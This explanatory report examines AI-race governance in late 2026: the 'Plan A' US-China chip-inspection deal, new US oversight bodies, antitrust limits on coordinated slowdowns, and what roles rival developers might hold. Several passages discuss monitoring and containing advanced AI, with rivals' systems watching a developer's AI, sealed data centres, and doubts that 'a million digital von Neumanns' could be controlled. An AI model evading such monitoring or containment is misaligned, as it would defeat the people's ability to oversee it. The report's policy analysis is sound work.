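The deal depends on both governments being able to track advanced chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that only a few factories make these chips and that both governments would station inspectors in them. Investigators would trace existing chips through sales records and find about 98.5% of them. Each country would then move its chips into licensed data centres that the other could monitor. The planners assume that China would cheat with the remaining 1.5%, but calculate that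 it would need more than ten years to build a dangerous system with them.

Existing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would keep training and selling models up to a limit that both countries raised together. They would have to publish their training methods so that companies that were behind could catch up. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he wants this because otherwise a few chief executives or one president might control armies of geniuses. In the mid-2030s, everyone would pause at about the level of the best human experts and spend roughly a decade on alignment.

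A founder whose company is behind would do better under this plan than under any of the others, because he would keep his company and get the leader's methods. Investors would keep their shares, but competition between nearly identical products would probably hold profits down. Researchers would keep their jobs for a while. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans would have paid work, and most people would live on a citizen's dividend worth $25,000 a year at first and far more later. Other countries would join as observers with hardly any vote, in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

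Competing companies and countries would also use their own AI systems to monitor each developer's AI and report anything suspicious to people. This is one of the few designs in which a rival has both a reason to look for problems and a system good enough to find them.

Either government could end the deal by walking out. To discourage that, the planners want both sides, if the deal breaks down, to destroy the data centres built since it began. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, they see about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or weaken badly before 2040, and about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach expert-level AI undetected. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of catastrophe even with the plan in place.

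One commenter there thought no amount of regulation would keep control of "a million digital von Neumanns". The planners' answer is mostly to keep AI systems of that level in sealed data centres and not to build anything smarter until they know how to make it safe.

Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government, thought Plan A resembled ideas he had been hearing for years, in which somebody solves alignment and hands the solution to the United Nations. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that private companies would do the work while regulators set minimum standards. If regulators banned a new training method, anyone could check the decision against the published evidence, which would expose a bad decision but wouldn't by itself reverse it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that attempting the plan would defeat the planners' own aims and destroy things its author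 values.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the objection that matters most to rival companies. If the government believes that superintelligence is near and very dangerous, the reader asked, why would it leave the technology with private companies? It has the legal powers to take them over, and voters don't much like these companies. The plan requires a president who is alarmed enough to make a deal with China but still willing to leave OpenAI and Anthropic in business, which is possible but not something a founder can rely on.

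### What exists in late 2026

None of these institutions exists yet. Most of the bodies that do exist date from the autumn of 2026, and none of them gives a developer any control over a competitor:

| Body | Who belongs to it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | The director of national intelligence and other federal officials | Coordinates government policy |
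| Justice Department task force | Senior department officials, the FBI and others | Coordinates investigations and lawsuits |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent groups such as METR | Depends on each company's promise |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | None yet |

The accord, signed on 29 September, comes closest to bringing rivals together. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chip designer AMD attended but didn't sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which implies that nobody can sue to enforce it.

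Each signatory is supposed to control its own models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee this work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor and no agreed method of testing. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore get no right to inspect each other. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, but a company far ahead of the others could stop attending.

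On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The groups they will consult include AI companies, consumers and religious organisations. Kupor is the closest to an industry member, as he was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

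A rival that suspected the winner had committed a crime would probably end up dealing with the Justice Department's task force, which the department announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force can ask federal prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation or bring charges. This could help the government act quickly and consistently, but it also gives a small group of political appointees more influence over whether the government acts at all.

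Embedded evaluators would be better placed to notice trouble early. Amodei proposed in September that groups such as METR get the same kind of access to a company's systems and training as employees, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, the news agency ANI reported. The evaluators would be more credible than a rival because they wouldn't work for a competitor. However, they would keep their access only as long as the company allowed it, and Anthropic has already redacted part of what METR found in its data.

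Trump has also said he is considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but he has not named any members or explained its powers. If he filled it with company executives, it would look a lot like the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*.

### What competitors may legally agree

American antitrust law limits what these bodies could do. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to develop AI more slowly can look like a promise to produce less. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for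 a waiver.

Officials are unsympathetic to Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption. Ferguson said it "sure sounds like moat-digging" for companies to want both new regulations and an exemption, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced antitrust law under the previous president, thought existing law was enough. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, agreed that the companies needed no waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

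The critics are probably right about sharing safety information. In 2014 the government said that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyberattacks, and warnings about dangerous AI behaviour seem very similar. But Mondaq's lawyers note that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Holland & Knight finds only partial protection in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress wrote that law for companies that do research together, and it is a poor fit for an agreement to do less research. Guidance from officials wouldn't stop private lawsuits. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

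Antitrust law is an even bigger obstacle to the deals that would give rivals a role. If competitors agreed that the winner would pay the losers 30%, a court might call it profit pooling, which the Supreme Court condemned in *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969), a case about two Tucson newspapers that shared profits and stopped competing. The Clayton Act generally forbids one person to be a director of two large competing companies, so a rival's founder could usually take a voting seat on the winner's board only after giving up his own company. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 as the two companies came into competition.

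Non-voting shares raise fewer legal problems, which may be one reason Google's stake in Anthropic has no votes. Congress could change the law. In 1970, the year after the Tucson decision, it passed the Newspaper Preservation Act, which allowed some newspapers to make the kind of arrangement the court had condemned. An exemption that let AI companies share power after the race would need clear limits, because they could also use it to divide the market while the race was still going on.

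### Whether rivals deserve more than other citizens

Even if a special place for rivals were legal and enforceable, they might not deserve one. The best argument that they do is that the winner used their work. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's large language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. But the winner will also have used publicly funded science and the writing of millions of people who never worked for an AI company, and if contributing earns a share, those people have earned one too.

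Unlike most citizens, the developers' founders chose to take part in the race. They knew it was dangerous, and some have said publicly how dangerous they think it is. It would be odd if risking everyone's safety gave them a larger say than the people they endangered. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about Amodei's waiver, writing that a small group of commercially aligned companies couldn't be allowed to write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere competes with those companies and would like a say itself, but Gomez's argument applies equally to a committee that included Cohere.

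The practical case for giving rivals a role is better, because they can slow down, hand over chips or inspect the winner's system, and ordinary citizens can't. It makes sense to offer them something in return, and a government might have to offer a great deal to a founder who could otherwise cause a disaster. But such offers could draw more people into the race, just as Standard Oil's purchases led David Reighard to keep building refineries for it to buy. Promising every frontier developer a seat would give investors a reason to fund another one, and in most of the race models, more competitors make the outcome worse. A government could limit this by rewarding companies only for what they give up, and by excluding any founded after it announced the scheme.

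An institution could also attach the role to a task instead of to the people who lost. For example, rival developers might nominate inspectors for the winner's system, and a court or legislature would appoint them for fixed terms and could remove them. The inspectors would have access to the system and the right to publish what they found, but no vote on the superintelligence's purpose beyond their vote as citizens. This would keep most of the benefit of their expertise and make a cartel less likely, since they would hold no share of power that they might collude to protect.

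Many founders would refuse such terms while they still had a chance of winning. Getting them to stop might then require offering them a temporary vote, as the ANC offered the National Party cabinet seats in South Africa. Slovo argued that the ANC needed the party's cooperation for a while, never that the party deserved its seats.
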